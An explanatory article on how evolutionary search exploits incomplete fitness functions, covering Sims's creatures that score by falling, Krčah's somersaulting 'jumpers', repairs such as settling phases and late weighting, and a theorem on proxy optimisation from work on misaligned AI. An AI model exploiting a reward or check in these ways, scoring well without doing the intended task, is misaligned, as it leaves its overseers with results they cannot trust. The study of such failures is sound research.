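# How evolutionary search exploits fitness functions that reward only part of the intended behaviour

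## Fitness functions and what they leave out

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer search method modelled on natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, tests each one, and breeds the next population from those that did best. Engineers use these algorithms to design lenses, circuits and robot controllers, and biologists use them to study evolution. In engineering work, a piece of code called the fitness function gives each candidate a numerical score, and these scores determine which candidates reproduce.

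The fitness score is supposed to stand for something the designer wants, such as a robot that walks or a program that sorts. This intended behaviour usually includes requirements that nobody wrote into the fitness function, often because they seemed too obvious. Search then sometimes produces a candidate that scores very well without doing what the designer intended. In 1994, the computer scientist Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for speed over the ground and got tall bodies that fell over. Researchers have since reported similar results in robotics, program repair, video games and reinforcement learning, where a single program learns by trial and error to collect reward.

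### One generation, step by step

Each candidate has a genotype, which is the string of symbols that the algorithm copies and alters, and a phenotype, which is the body or behaviour that the string encodes. *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* (Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer, 2021) mentions a simple fitness function that counts the ones in a string of bits. Suppose each of six bits switches on one motor of a small legged robot. A random start might give the genotypes 110100, 011011, 000100 and 101000. The algorithm then evaluates each genotype, meaning it runs one test and assigns a score, and the scores are 3, 4, 1 and 2.

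Selection keeps the two best strings, 110100 and 011011, as parents. Recombination cuts both after the third bit and swaps the tails, which yields 110011 and 011100. Mutation then flips a random bit in each child, perhaps the third bit of the first and the last bit of the second. The results, 111011 and 011101, score 5 and 4. They replace the two discarded strings, raising the population's average score from 2.5 to 4 in one generation. A real run repeats the cycle many times, usually with a larger population.

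None of these steps refers to the robot's purpose. If the designer wanted it to walk, the count of running motors is a partial measure, because it tracks only one feature of the intended behaviour, the use of motors. The string 111111 scores the full 6 whether the robot walks or shakes on the spot. If the robot only shakes, it is an exploit, a candidate that scores highly without showing the intended behaviour. Partial measures do not always lead to exploits, since the intended behaviour may be the easiest way to a high score. But Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) remark in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of anecdotes from the field, that a loophole in the score is often easier for evolution to reach than the outcome the experimenter wanted.

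### Three ways for a run to fail

A disappointing run can have quite different causes, and the repair depends on the cause.

A fitness score can be computed correctly and still omit part of the intended behaviour. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved optical system that beat the best designs of an earlier, non-evolutionary optimiser by a factor of two. It met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The evaluator, the code that computes the score, had made no error, because the specification contained no requirement that ruled out such a lens.

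In other cases the evaluator computes a false score. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' energy model as the fitness function. The search placed all the atoms at a single point in space, for which the model returned a very low energy. The physicists patched the model, the next run violated another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues classify this case as a misspecified fitness function, although they have a separate category for bugs, so the boundary between the two is not sharp. A workable test is whether the candidate would keep its score if the evaluator calculated everything correctly. The thick lens would keep its score, unlike the superimposed atoms.

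Finally, the search may never reach a good solution, even though the score would reward one. For example, a robot might have to find objects and carry them to a nest, with a score that counts the objects in the nest at the end. Probably no robot in a random first generation delivers anything, so every candidate scores zero and selection can't favour any of them. *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) discusses this difficulty, known as the bootstrap problem, at length. A population can also lose its variety too early (premature convergence), or improvements in the score can lead away from the solution (deception). These runs end with poor scores, so there is no exploit to find. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) makes a similar distinction for a family of reinforcement learning methods. It separates errors that score a bad output above the best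 one, which encourage exploitation, from errors that give a bad output a middling score, which can stall learning near that output.

Doncieux and Mouret (2014), in *Beyond black-box optimization*, sort the remedies in a way that fits this division. The remedy for an incomplete score is what they call a goal refiner, which adds requirements and so changes which candidates are best. A faulty evaluator has to be debugged. If the search has stalled, it needs a process helper, which Doncieux (2014) defines in *evo to devo* as making the search more efficient without changing the optimum. Using a process helper when the score is incomplete may only bring the exploit sooner.

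### Why stronger selection makes the unmeasured features worse

Selecting for a higher score can change features the score doesn't measure, depending on whether they compete with the measured features for the same resources.

Suppose each candidate divides 10 units of some resource (body mass, energy, lines of code) between a measured feature m and an unmeasured feature u, so that m + u = 10. The designer needs both, and the intended value is m × u. Fitness is m alone. The starting population has nine candidates, with m running from 1 to 9. The averages among the survivors depend on how many of the nine selection keeps:

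| Candidates kept | Average m (fitness) | Average u | Average intended value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 5.0 | 5.0 | 18.3 |
| Best six | 6.5 | 3.5 | 19.8 |
| Best three | 8.0 | 2.0 | 15.3 |
| Best one | 9.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |

Harder selection lowers u at every step, because the candidates with the highest m put the least of the shared budget into u. Intended value rises under mild selection, since the weakest candidates had too little m, and then falls as selection gets harder. If mutation later produces a candidate with m = 10 and u = 0, it beats every other candidate but is worth nothing to the designer. If there were no shared budget and u had no connection with m, selection on m would leave the average of u at about 5, and later mutations would make it drift.

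Economists encountered this pattern in monetary policy. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar form: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

### The theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of the budget argument. Their model describes the world by L attributes, all of which a person cares about. The person's utility U is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. A state s is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so raising one attribute eventually requires lowering another. Each attribute i has a lower bound bᵢ. A machine receives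 a proxy utility that depends on only J of the attributes (J < L) and is continuous and strictly increasing in them. The machine gradually increases proxy utility, which in the long run either approaches the highest level that any feasible state allows or grows without limit.

Their first theorem is that if this process converges to some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a measured attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the process would not have converged.

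The second theorem is about how much damage follows. Suppose that, for every u, the set of feasible states in which the person's utility is at least u is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, this means that any change to the world, pushed far enough, becomes either impossible or undesirable. Then for any utility level u, however low, any proxy of the kind described and any missing attribute, there is a threshold such that if the attribute's floor lies below it, complete optimisation brings utility down to u or lower. The converse also holds: if compactness fails, at least one proxy escapes the guarantee. The argument for the main direction resembles the first proof. Compactness ensures that one of the states with utility of at least u has the highest proxy score among them. If the floor is low enough, the machine can beat that score by lowering the missing attribute, so complete optimisation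 ends in a state with utility below u.

Compactness sounds exotic, but diminishing returns are enough to produce it under some further conditions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it holds when three things are true:

- the utility gained per unit of constraint used never rises as an attribute grows, and tends to zero;
- U and C are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute;
- the marginal cost of every attribute stays above some positive constant.

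The paper's example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a utility of 20. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement quality, fully optimising it gives those two about 7.1 each and the others 0, for a utility of about 14.1. In the paper's simulation, utility rises at first, levels off and then drops, much as in the table above.

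The first theorem transfers fairly well to evolutionary search wherever features compete. The second transfers less well, because an evolutionary run stops after a limited number of generations, possibly while intended value is still rising, and because many unmeasured features of a simulated body have a natural floor that is not very low. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) has two related results: a sufficiently capable maximiser of a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal, whereas an agent with sufficiently constrained capabilities can do better than the starting level.

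Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine remedies. One is to hold the missing attributes constant, which is hard when nobody has listed them. Another is to let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that matter most in the current state. Designers of fitness functions do something similar when they inspect a winning solution, rewrite the fitness function and run the search again. Replacing the proxy is guaranteed to bring improvement only if the optimiser takes small steps and wastes no resources, and an evolutionary run meets neither condition.

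### How much to write into the score

When a fitness function leaves out part of the intended behaviour, the natural response is to add it. Nelson and colleagues surveyed what happens when robot designers do this, mostly in work with real robots. They sort fitness functions into seven classes by how much the designer must know about the solution in advance.

Aggregate functions, near one end of the range, measure only what the robot achieved. The score was the distance between the ball's starting and final positions for a dog-like robot pushing a ball, and the distance travelled for several walking robots. Such a score leaves search free to find methods that no designer would have proposed, but it does not distinguish acceptable methods from unacceptable ones. One group let its simulated robots settle before measuring began, to avoid selecting bodies that moved only by falling. Nelson and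 colleagues note that even this small precaution builds in some of the designer's knowledge.

Behavioural functions, near the other end, combine several hand-made terms for how the robot acts. To obtain obstacle avoidance, a designer might reward turning whenever the front sensors register something close. As noted in the survey, the robots then evolve to turn when their sensors fire, which is not quite the same as avoiding obstacles. The extra terms replace one partial measure with another, because the score now specifies the method and may no longer check the result. Tailored functions lie between these classes and mix both kinds of term. For example, a robot that must reach a lamp might earn points for getting nearer to it, but this reward becomes a problem when walls and corridors force a detour.

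Nelson and colleagues tend to favour aggregate scores. They think that behavioural functions mainly optimise strategies people have already designed, and that complex behaviour in general will require selection on outcomes. The main obstacle is the bootstrap problem, which one experiment in the survey got round by switching scores. Teams of robots in a maze competed to find each other's markers, normally gaining 1.5 points per win and losing 0.5 per draw and 1 per loss. Whenever no controller in the population could win a game, the score was instead the maximum distance travelled, minus penalties for getting stuck and for impossible motor commands. After 450 generations of 40 controllers each, the best controllers could compete with hand-designed opponents. This is good evidence that outcome scores can work after some help at the start, but weaker evidence about exploits, because a contest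 with a clear winner leaves less room for them than a score such as distance.

### What a collection of anecdotes can prove

Many of the well-known exploits appear in the collection by Lehman and colleagues. The organisers sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists on digital evolution, received 90 submissions and selected 32 as "greatest hits". The people who submitted these became co-authors, so the accounts are mostly first-hand. The stories fall into four groups: misspecified fitness functions, bugs that evolution exposed, legitimate solutions better than anyone expected, and convergence with biology. Only the first two are mainly about exploits.

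The collection is strong evidence that fitness functions can fail in this way. One well-documented creature that falls instead of walking is enough to show it, and similar stories from optics, geophysics and program repair make it unlikely that a single laboratory's habits are responsible. The collection is nearly useless for estimating how often such failures happen. Researchers had to notice a surprise, remember it and answer the call, and the organisers then picked the best stories. Nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened. The ratio of 32 to 90 is a result of the editing and doesn't measure how often fitness functions fail. Lehman and colleagues say that a gap between what experimenters meant to select and what they selected is probably the most common way in which digital evolution surprises its practitioners, but this is experienced people's judgement about the share of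 surprises, not the share of runs.

The published literature has the opposite bias. Lehman and colleagues point out that papers conventionally report the final successful experiments as if there had been no others, and Nelson and colleagues suspect that most attempts that produced no working controller were never published. An exploit that a designer noticed and fixed within a few days would not be recorded in either place. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying practitioners to measure how often they encounter such surprises, though a survey would also depend on what people remember and choose to report.

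## Simulated creatures that fell instead of walking

Karl Sims evolved his falling creatures at Thinking Machines and described the work in two papers in 1994. In one, the creatures evolved to swim, walk, jump or follow a light, and in the other they evolved to compete for a cube. Earlier researchers had evolved controllers for bodies that a person had designed, but Sims evolved the morphology (the body plan) and the controller (the network that moves it) together. This made falling a much bigger problem, because the bodies could evolve to be taller and so travel farther by falling.

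### How the system worked

A creature consists of rigid rectangular blocks connected by joints. Its genotype is a directed graph, a network of nodes linked by arrows. Each node describes one kind of block, including its dimensions, the type of joint that attaches it and how far that joint can turn. An arrow gives the position, angle and scale at which to attach the next block. An arrow can lead back to its own node, so a short genotype can produce a long chain of segments. Two arrows to the same node can produce a pair of matching legs.

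Most of the controller is in the same graph, because each block has its own small circuit. Sensors detect joint angles, contact and the direction of a light. Neurons combine these signals through functions such as sums, products and thresholds, and some neurons oscillate without any input. Effectors apply the results as forces at the joints. Sims made the maximum force of a muscle proportional to the cross-section of the parts it joins, while mass grows with volume. A creature twice as large in every dimension therefore has four times the strength and eight times the mass. This makes it harder for large creatures to walk, but they can still fall because falling requires no strength.

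A run typically used a population of 300. The computer grew each creature from its genotype, placed it in a simulated world and measured its behaviour for perhaps ten seconds. Creatures with too many parts, or with parts that stayed stuck inside each other, scored zero without a full test. To save computing time, the program also stopped a test early if the creature wasn't moving or was doing somewhat worse than the weakest survivor of the previous generation. The best fifth of the population survived, and their offspring filled the remaining 240 places. Survivors with higher scores had more offspring. On average, 40% of the offspring had a single parent, 30% came from a crossover of two graphs, and 30% came from grafting one graph onto another. Sims ran each evolution for 50 to 100 generations, and 100 generations might take about three hours on 32 processors.

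Karl Sims used the word "walking" loosely, for any kind of movement over land. The successful creatures included shufflers, inchworms, hoppers and some with legs, and a few rocked themselves forward by wagging a limb in the air. All of these counted as intended behaviour because they kept moving, unlike a creature that fell over once and then lay still.

### Why a tall body scores well by falling

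Creatures on land were scored on speed, excluding vertical velocity. Lehman and colleagues describe the score as the average ground velocity over ten simulated seconds. Under this score, the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted as they landed, which carried them further. In 1994, Sims gave the problem only one sentence, noting that creatures on land may reach high velocities just by falling. The description of tall, rigid bodies comes from Lehman and colleagues' account, written 24 years later, but it is first-hand because Sims is a co-author. The outtakes in Sims's 1994 video, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, also show creatures that found unexpected ways to cheat.

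If fitness is the average ground speed of the centre of mass, a creature can score by falling over. A uniform pole 5 metres tall, leaning one degree from the vertical and pivoting on a foot that doesn't slip, hits the ground after about 3 seconds under normal gravity. Its centre of mass has then moved almost 2.5 metres sideways, which averages about 0.25 metres per second over a ten-second test. A 10-metre pole moves its centre of mass almost 5 metres and still lands in under 5 seconds, so it scores about twice as much. The score grows in proportion to height as long as the pole lands before the test ends.

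The winning bodies were rigid as well as tall, probably because a tower with loose joints would fold up and land close to its base.

Falling is also easy for an evolutionary algorithm to improve. If a mutation makes the pole 10% taller, the score rises by about 10%, and the controller doesn't have to change. Walking requires a body and a rhythm that suit each other, and a mutation to either can make them incompatible. Most creatures in a random first generation hardly move, so a pole that topples is likely to score among the best.

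The simulator calculated these falls correctly, since a real tower's centre of mass would also move sideways as it fell. Other creatures did exploit faults in the simulator. Here the fault was in the score, which measured distance covered per second but did not measure whether the creature could keep travelling.

### Different repairs for land and water

To stop land creatures from scoring by falling over, Sims added an unscored settling phase before the evaluation. The program ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass reached a stable minimum height, then switched both on and started to measure. A leaning tower fell during the settling phase, so it began the evaluation on the ground with no height left to convert into speed.

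Switching off friction has two effects that Sims doesn't spell out. The feet can slide, so a body propped up like a stepladder collapses. Flat ground can then push the creature only upwards, so its centre of mass sinks straight down and the creature as a whole carries no sideways momentum into the scored part of the test.

Swimmers could not gain speed by falling, because Sims simulated water by turning off gravity and adding viscous drag. They could instead push off once and coast. To favour creatures that kept moving, Sims gave more weight to velocities in the final phase of the test, when drag would have slowed a coasting creature. He also used the maximum distance from the starting point to reward swimming in a straight line. A creature that circles with a radius of 1 metre can never get more than 2 metres from where it started, however fast it swims.

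Sims gives settling as the remedy for falling on land and late weighting as the remedy for the single push in water. The two remedies are easy to confuse because a fall and a single push both put all the movement at the start of the test. Lehman and colleagues also mention only a period of relaxation as the remedy for falling. Sims writes that he "again" used speed for walking, so he may have kept the late weighting too, but he doesn't present it as a remedy for falling.

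### What late weighting would do to a fall

The difference matters, because late weighting on its own is a poor defence against falling. Suppose a faller moves 2.5 metres in the first 2 seconds of a ten-second test and then lies still. A second creature shuffles along at a steady 0.15 metres per second. Let a be a creature's average speed in the first half of the test, b its average speed in the second half, and w the weight on the second half. The score is then

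(a + w × b) / (1 + w).

The faller scores a = 0.5 in the first half and b = 0 in the second, while the shuffler scores 0.15 in both. With equal weights, the faller wins by 0.25 to 0.15. If the second half counts three times as much as the first, the faller's score drops to 0.125 and the shuffler wins with 0.15. If the second half counts w times as much as the first, the two tie when 0.5 / (1 + w) = 0.15, so the shuffler wins once w exceeds about 2.33.

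The repair seems to work for the first two creatures. But a third creature might hold its tower upright for the first half of the test and then let it fall, which would give it a = 0 and b = 0.5.

| Weight on the second half | Early faller | Shuffler | Late faller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 2.33 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.15 | 0.455 |

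The late faller beats the shuffler at every weight in the table, and its lead increases as the weighting gets stronger. Late weighting changes the best time to use stored energy, but creatures can still use it. Early fallers can also overcome any fixed weight by being taller, at least until the fall takes too long to fit into the first half. A tower twice as tall that falls 5 metres in the first half has a = 1, so the weight needed to put it behind the shuffler rises from 2.33 to 5.67.

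A passive pole is unlikely to fall that late, since the 5-metre pole would have to start within roughly a thousandth of a degree of vertical to land at 7 seconds. A creature would need muscles that hold the tower up and then release it, which is more complicated, although Sims's controllers did have oscillators and memory elements that could time the release. His rule for stopping tests early, which he introduced to save computing time, probably also helped screen out late fallers, because a tower that stands still for 5 seconds looks like a creature that isn't going to move.

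Letting a creature settle before measurement begins prevents a passive tower from scoring by falling, regardless of its height or how the test is weighted, because the tower has already collapsed. Giving more weight to the later part of the test works better in water than on land. A tower has to get up before it can fall again, but a swimmer's muscles don't run out of energy in these simulations, so a creature that pushes repeatedly can outscore one that pushes once, whether early or late.

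### Towers that stand until their muscles tip them

The settling phase could still leave a creature with height to fall from. This is an inference from how the procedure works, since Sims doesn't report such a creature. The phase ends when the centre of mass reaches a stable minimum, which needn't be the lowest position the body could take. For example, a block standing on a flat end is stable and will stay upright with its muscles off and no friction under it.

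A solid block 5 metres tall and half a metre wide will tip over its bottom edge if its centre of mass is raised by about 1.2 centimetres. The centre of mass then drops by more than 2 metres and ends up 2.75 metres to the side, for an average speed of 0.275 metres per second over ten seconds. A small limb pushing against the floor, or a weight swinging at the top, might be enough to start the fall, and gravity would do the rest of the work. Such a tower would stay upright through the settling phase and still beat the shuffler.

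Similar behaviour evolved in *Evolution and learning in differentiable robots* (2024), in which Strgar, Matthews and colleagues bred two-dimensional robots made of masses and springs, with some springs able to contract and expand. Each generation had 10,000 parents and 10,000 offspring. Before scoring a new body, the computer trained its controller network through 35 rounds of gradient descent, a method that repeatedly adjusts the network to improve the result. The score was the robot's best net displacement in a 4-second test. On flat ground, many runs passed through a stage of what Strgar and colleagues call "leaning towers", tall bodies that oscillate until they tip over. They explain that it is easier to produce taller offspring that fall further than stable offspring that learn a gait of comparable range.

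This is good evidence for half of the inference, that evolved bodies can use their muscles to start a fall and that selection then favours height. It also shows that giving every body a chance to learn to walk doesn't remove the problem. It is weaker evidence about settling, because Strgar and colleagues describe the towers as unstable, so some might have collapsed with their muscles off. A 4-second test also favours one-off movements more than a 10-second test does. Robots with proper gaits also evolved in these experiments.

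A longer test would reduce the advantage of falling, however the fall starts, because toppling gains a fixed distance while a shuffler keeps moving. The block in the example gains 2.75 metres, which the shuffler covers in a little over 18 seconds, so the shuffler travels farther in any longer test. For a block of the same width and twice the height, the test would have to last about 35 seconds. However, lengthening the test would add substantially to the total computing time, most of which already goes into simulating the creatures.

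### Whether late weighting held in water

In 1999 and early 2000, Taylor and Massey, two researchers at the software company MathEngine, rebuilt Sims's system on ordinary PCs. They report in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* that they followed his design closely, with runs of 50 to 100 generations and a population of usually 300. They replaced the blocks with round-ended cylinders, whose collisions take less computation to detect, and used muscles that drive a joint towards a desired angle.

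The first fitness function was simply the distance moved by the centre of mass, and it again produced creatures that pushed only once. In the water, they thrust themselves away from the starting point and soon slowed to a halt. Repeating the thrust would have improved their score, but in many runs the population got stuck. One-push creatures took over because they outscored the mostly useless creatures of the early generations, and no easy series of mutations led from one push to many.

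Taylor and Massey then tried late weighting, which led to "some improvements", but populations still got stuck on one-push creatures fairly often. This is the most direct test of Sims's repair by other people, and the result is less favourable than his own remark, in which he mentioned no difficulties. It isn't clear how large the improvement was, because Taylor and Massey didn't count successful and failed runs under each score. Their simulator and muscles also differed from his. Still, the failure they describe is plausible, because a coasting swimmer can have the highest score in an early generation where nothing else swims, even after late weighting lowers that score.

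Sims's two requirements for swimmers, to keep going and to go straight, interfere with each other. To reward creatures that keep going, the program gives more weight to movement late in the test, so it has to measure each part of the test separately. The designer must then either count movement in any direction, which gives a creature no reason to swim straight, or choose one direction in advance. A single measurement at the end of the test would have avoided this choice.

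In some runs, creatures exploited the way position was measured by folding into a compact shape and then unfolding in one direction during the test, which shifted their centre of mass without any real travel. Taylor and Massey tried several other measures, including the distance moved by the body part that moved least. That measure would also give a low score to a creature that simply fell over, because a tower that pivots on its foot leaves the foot in place. It would still reward a somersault, which moves every part of the body.

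They also could not be sure that a creature would keep moving after its test ended, however long the test was. Their tests lasted between 10 and 50 simulated seconds. They concluded that a careful enough fitness function could presumably exclude each unwanted behaviour, but that writing one defeats part of the purpose, since they had hoped to specify only the general behaviour and let the computer find the details.

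### The contest for a cube

In the second 1994 paper, Sims replaced speed with a contest. Two creatures start on opposite sides of a cube, and after 8 seconds the program measures the shortest distance from each creature's surface to the centre of the cube. If these final distances are d₁ and d₂, the scores are

f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁) / (d₁ + d₂)

f₂ = 1 + (d₁ − d₂) / (d₁ + d₂).

The two creatures' scores lie between 0 and 2 and always average 1. For example, a creature that ends 0.2 units from the centre while its opponent is 1.8 units away gets 1.8, and the opponent gets 0.2. A creature can therefore gain by approaching the cube or by keeping its opponent away from it. If a creature touches the cube on the side opposite its own centre of mass, the program reduces its measured distance further, so wrapping around the cube scores higher than just touching it.

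An obvious strategy for a tall body in the contest is to fall onto the cube. Scoring only the end of the test does not prevent this, because the score measures position, and a body that falls onto the cube in the first 2 seconds is still lying there after 8. In the swimming test, the score measured velocity, so a creature that had stopped moving earned nothing more.

Sims called this strategy inelegant, but doesn't say whether he had seen it happen or only expected it. He took two precautions against it. First, each creature starts behind a plane that slopes up away from the cube, and the program pushes the creature forward until it touches both the plane and the ground. A taller body touches the plane sooner, so it has to start further back. Second, before placing a creature in its starting zone, the program lets its body relax under gravity until it reaches a stable minimum, much as in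 the walking test.

How well the sloping plane works depends on its angle, α, which Sims doesn't give in the text. A thin upright pole of height h has to start h / tan(α) behind the line where the plane meets the ground. When it falls forward, its tip lands a distance h in front of its base. At 45 degrees the tip lands exactly on the line however tall the pole is, so a taller pole gains nothing. At 60 degrees the pole starts about 0.58h behind the line and reaches 0.42h beyond it, so taller poles still get further, though by less than they would without the plane.

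Sims wrote that relaxing the bodies "further discouraged" strategies based only on potential energy, and the cautious wording fits his results. Some of the creatures he lists reached out while falling forward and landed on top of the cube. They combined muscle with a fall, like the tower inferred earlier, and evolved despite both precautions. It is less clear that they were exploits, because the aim of the contest was to control the cube, and a creature that lands on it does control it for the moment.

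The contest's evolving opponents were another safeguard that a speed test lacks. In most runs Sims used two separate species, and every creature competed against the best member of the other species from the previous generation. A creature that dropped onto the cube might lose to one that pushed the cube aside first. Falling wasn't what won against the strongest opponents. When he later played the best creatures from many runs against each other, the overall winner was a two-armed creature that batted the cube sideways with one arm and caught it with the other. Its closest rival was an arm that followed the cube using light sensors.

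### Later robots, and a missing experiment

Settling phases continued to appear in evolutionary robotics, sometimes for a different reason. Benureau and Tani (2020), in *Morphological Development at the Evolutionary Timescale*, evolved gaits for simulated starfish robots with six tentacles and scored them by the distance covered in a 60-second test. The program drops each robot from just above the ground, then keeps its motors off for 9.42 seconds. Benureau and Tani added this delay to stop robots from using the drop to bounce, which could make the scores chaotic. Only the gait evolved, while the body followed a fixed schedule of growth, so evolution couldn't produce taller robots that scored well by falling over.

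Several other projects penalise a fall instead of removing its energy beforehand. In *A Minimal Developmental Model Can Increase Evolvability in Soft Robots* (2017), a soft robot that rolls onto its top layer gets a fitness of zero and its test ends at once. *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025) searched for good starting poses by trying random ones and measuring average speed, and subtracted 100 points if the robot fell over. Such a rule also catches a tower tipped by its own muscles, which letting the creature settle beforehand may miss. However, the designer has to define a fall. A ban on rolling over would exclude a creature that somersaults continuously across the room, which Sims would have accepted as locomotion.

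Changing the score can also help if falling ends the measurement. *Evolved embodied phase coordination enables robust quadruped robot locomotion* (2019) describes a four-legged robot whose heavy legs and high centre of gravity made it prone to falling. Its designers scored distance walked because scoring speed often produced a "quick sprint and fall". They also added a term for stability. Distance and average speed rank robots identically in a test of fixed duration, so the switch from speed to distance presumably matters only where speed is averaged over the time before the fall.

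Recent examples of late weighting are harder to find. Reinforcement learning usually leans the other way, since it commonly discounts later rewards.

There seems to be no published experiment that repeated the same evolution with and without a settling phase, or with and without extra weight on late movement, and counted how many winners fell instead of walking. Such an experiment would take fairly little computing today. For now, the case for settling rests on Sims's report that it was necessary, the creatures he obtained afterwards and the mechanics of a fall. This evidence reasonably supports the claim that settling works against passive towers, but it gives no estimate of how often creatures that fall in other ways are still selected.

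The nearest controlled test concerns a different rule, which sets when a fall ends a training episode. In *Reset Dependence Is Embodied*, Qiu, Yang and Cygan (2026) took 100 simulated bodies that earlier researchers had evolved and used reinforcement learning to train new controllers to move them forward on flat ground. The reward was almost exactly forward speed. In one condition, an episode ended when the torso fell below half its starting height. In another, the limit was 20% of that height, and in a third, a fall didn't end the episode. Qiu and colleagues scored all the controllers with the same evaluator.

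The rule had a large effect on which bodies ranked best. The rankings of the 100 bodies under the strictest condition and under no limit had a correlation of only 0.21, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Random variation between training runs alone would have left the correlation at about 0.89. Bodies that had evolved for speed on flat ground earned 45% less reward when falls no longer ended the episode than they did under the 20% limit, while bodies from rough terrain earned 16% less. Since such a rule can reorder finished bodies this much, a settling phase could plausibly do the same. But Qiu and colleagues changed only how controllers were trained and didn't evolve new bodies under each rule, so their experiment can't show whether a rule prevents falling bodies from evolving.

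One of their checks does suggest a drawback to settling. Each episode began with a short drop, and 45 of the 100 bodies sank below half their starting height within a second if they did nothing. The drop itself accounted for part of that, but many of these bodies seem to need their muscles to stay up. A settling phase with the muscles off would make them start from a collapsed position, and the test would reward getting up as well as walking.

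## Jumping scores won without jumping

The tall bodies in Sims's walking test turned height into distance. In jumping, height is part of the goal, so it is easy to write a score that can't distinguish a creature that leaves the ground from one that is merely tall. Peter Krčah, a computer scientist at Charles University in Prague, wrote two such scores in a row. *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (Krčah, 2008) describes simulated robots built from jointed parts, with an encoding modelled on Sims's and a small neural network in each part. Jumping was one of four tasks, along with walking, swimming and following a light.

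### From static towers to somersaulting poles

Lehman and colleagues, including Krčah, describe the two scores. In Krčah's first experiments, a creature's fitness was the greatest height its centre of gravity reached during the test. Evolution produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground. Occasionally it produced a tall tower that stood still.

The tower scores well because a body's centre of gravity is above the ground even when the body is still. If the 15 cm creature's mass is spread evenly, its centre of gravity rests at 7.5 cm, and a 7 cm jump lifts it to 14.5 cm. More than half of that score is standing height. A uniform tower 30 cm tall has its centre of gravity at 15 cm and beats the jumper without moving. On these figures, higher scores were possible without jumping, and the runs that produced jumpers may have looked successful only because the search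 hadn't yet produced a tower of about that height.

To exclude the towers, Krčah changed the fitness to the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. A static tower now scored nothing, because its bottom block stayed on the floor. Some creatures evolved under the new score were extremely tall and appeared to jump almost ten times as high as before. When Krčah watched them, he saw that they weren't jumping. The body was a long thin pole with a few large blocks at the top, like a head. At the start of the test, the creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first and somersaulted, which carried the foot high into the air.

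A somersault of this kind scores roughly the length of the pole, so doubling the pole's length roughly doubles the score. In Sims's system, by contrast, doubling a real jumper in every dimension doesn't make it jump any higher, because its muscles supply eight times the energy (four times the force over twice the distance) but have to lift eight times the mass. If Krčah's muscles scaled similarly, making a jumper bigger would not have raised its tracked-block score.

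### Sims's jumping score

Sims had scored jumping by the maximum height above the ground of the creature's lowest part. Krčah's repair also used the lowest part, but his program chose that part only once. Lehman and colleagues describe it as the block that was "originally closest to the ground". Sims's description has no such condition, which suggests that his program identified the lowest part again at every moment, but he gives no formula to confirm this.

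Let zᵢ(t) be the height of block i above the ground at time t, and let k be the block that starts lowest. The two scores are then

Krčah: the maximum over t of zₖ(t)

Sims: the maximum over t of the minimum over i of zᵢ(t).

The lowest block at any moment is never higher than block k, so Sims's score can't exceed Krčah's for the same movement, but it can be much lower. Suppose a pole is 70 cm long, about ten times the height of the early jumps (Lehman and colleagues don't give the real poles' lengths). If it turns over with some part always touching the floor, its original foot rises to about 70 cm, while the clearance under the whole body stays at about zero.

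The table compares the pole with three other bodies. It also adds a fourth score that Krčah could have tried, which is how far the centre of gravity rises above its starting height. Heights are in centimetres, and the top-heavy pole's centre of gravity is at 60 cm.

| Creature | Highest centre of gravity | Highest position of the block that started lowest (Krčah's repair) | Greatest clearance under the whole body (Sims) | Rise of the centre of gravity |
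|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cm creature that jumps 7 cm | 14.5 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 70 cm tower that stands still | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 cm top-heavy pole that turns over | 60 | about 70 | about 0 | 0 |
| 70 cm uniform pole that starts flat and stands up | 35 | up to 70 | 0 | 35 |

Only the clearance score ranks the jumper first, but a creature can exploit it too. Suppose the top-heavy pole kicks so hard that it swings level within a fifth of a second, with both ends off the floor. In that time, gravity lowers its centre of gravity by about 20 cm. For an instant the whole body is roughly 40 cm above the ground, minus half the thickness of the head, so the creature earns a high score even though its centre of gravity has only fallen. This is an inference from the mechanics, and Sims reports no such creature. He writes that a number of simple jumpers evolved, and that they varied less than his swimmers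 and walkers.

Scoring each creature by the smaller of its clearance and the rise of its centre of gravity would give zero to this fast flip, the tower and both poles in the table. But the bootstrap problem would return, because any creature that never quite leaves the ground would score zero, however close it comes. Krčah's tracked block gave early generations something to improve, since a creature could score a little by lifting one foot. A settling phase like the one Sims used for walkers might also have helped, because a thin, top-heavy pole would probably have toppled before the test began.

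Sims mentions an alternative score, the average height of the creature's lowest part over the whole test, which mainly rewards repeated jumping. A 7 cm jump lasts about 0.24 seconds, with an average clearance of about 4.7 cm. One such jump in a ten-second test averages only 0.1 cm, while hopping without a pause averages nearly 4.7 cm. A designer who wants a single high jump therefore needs a different score from one who wants steady hopping.

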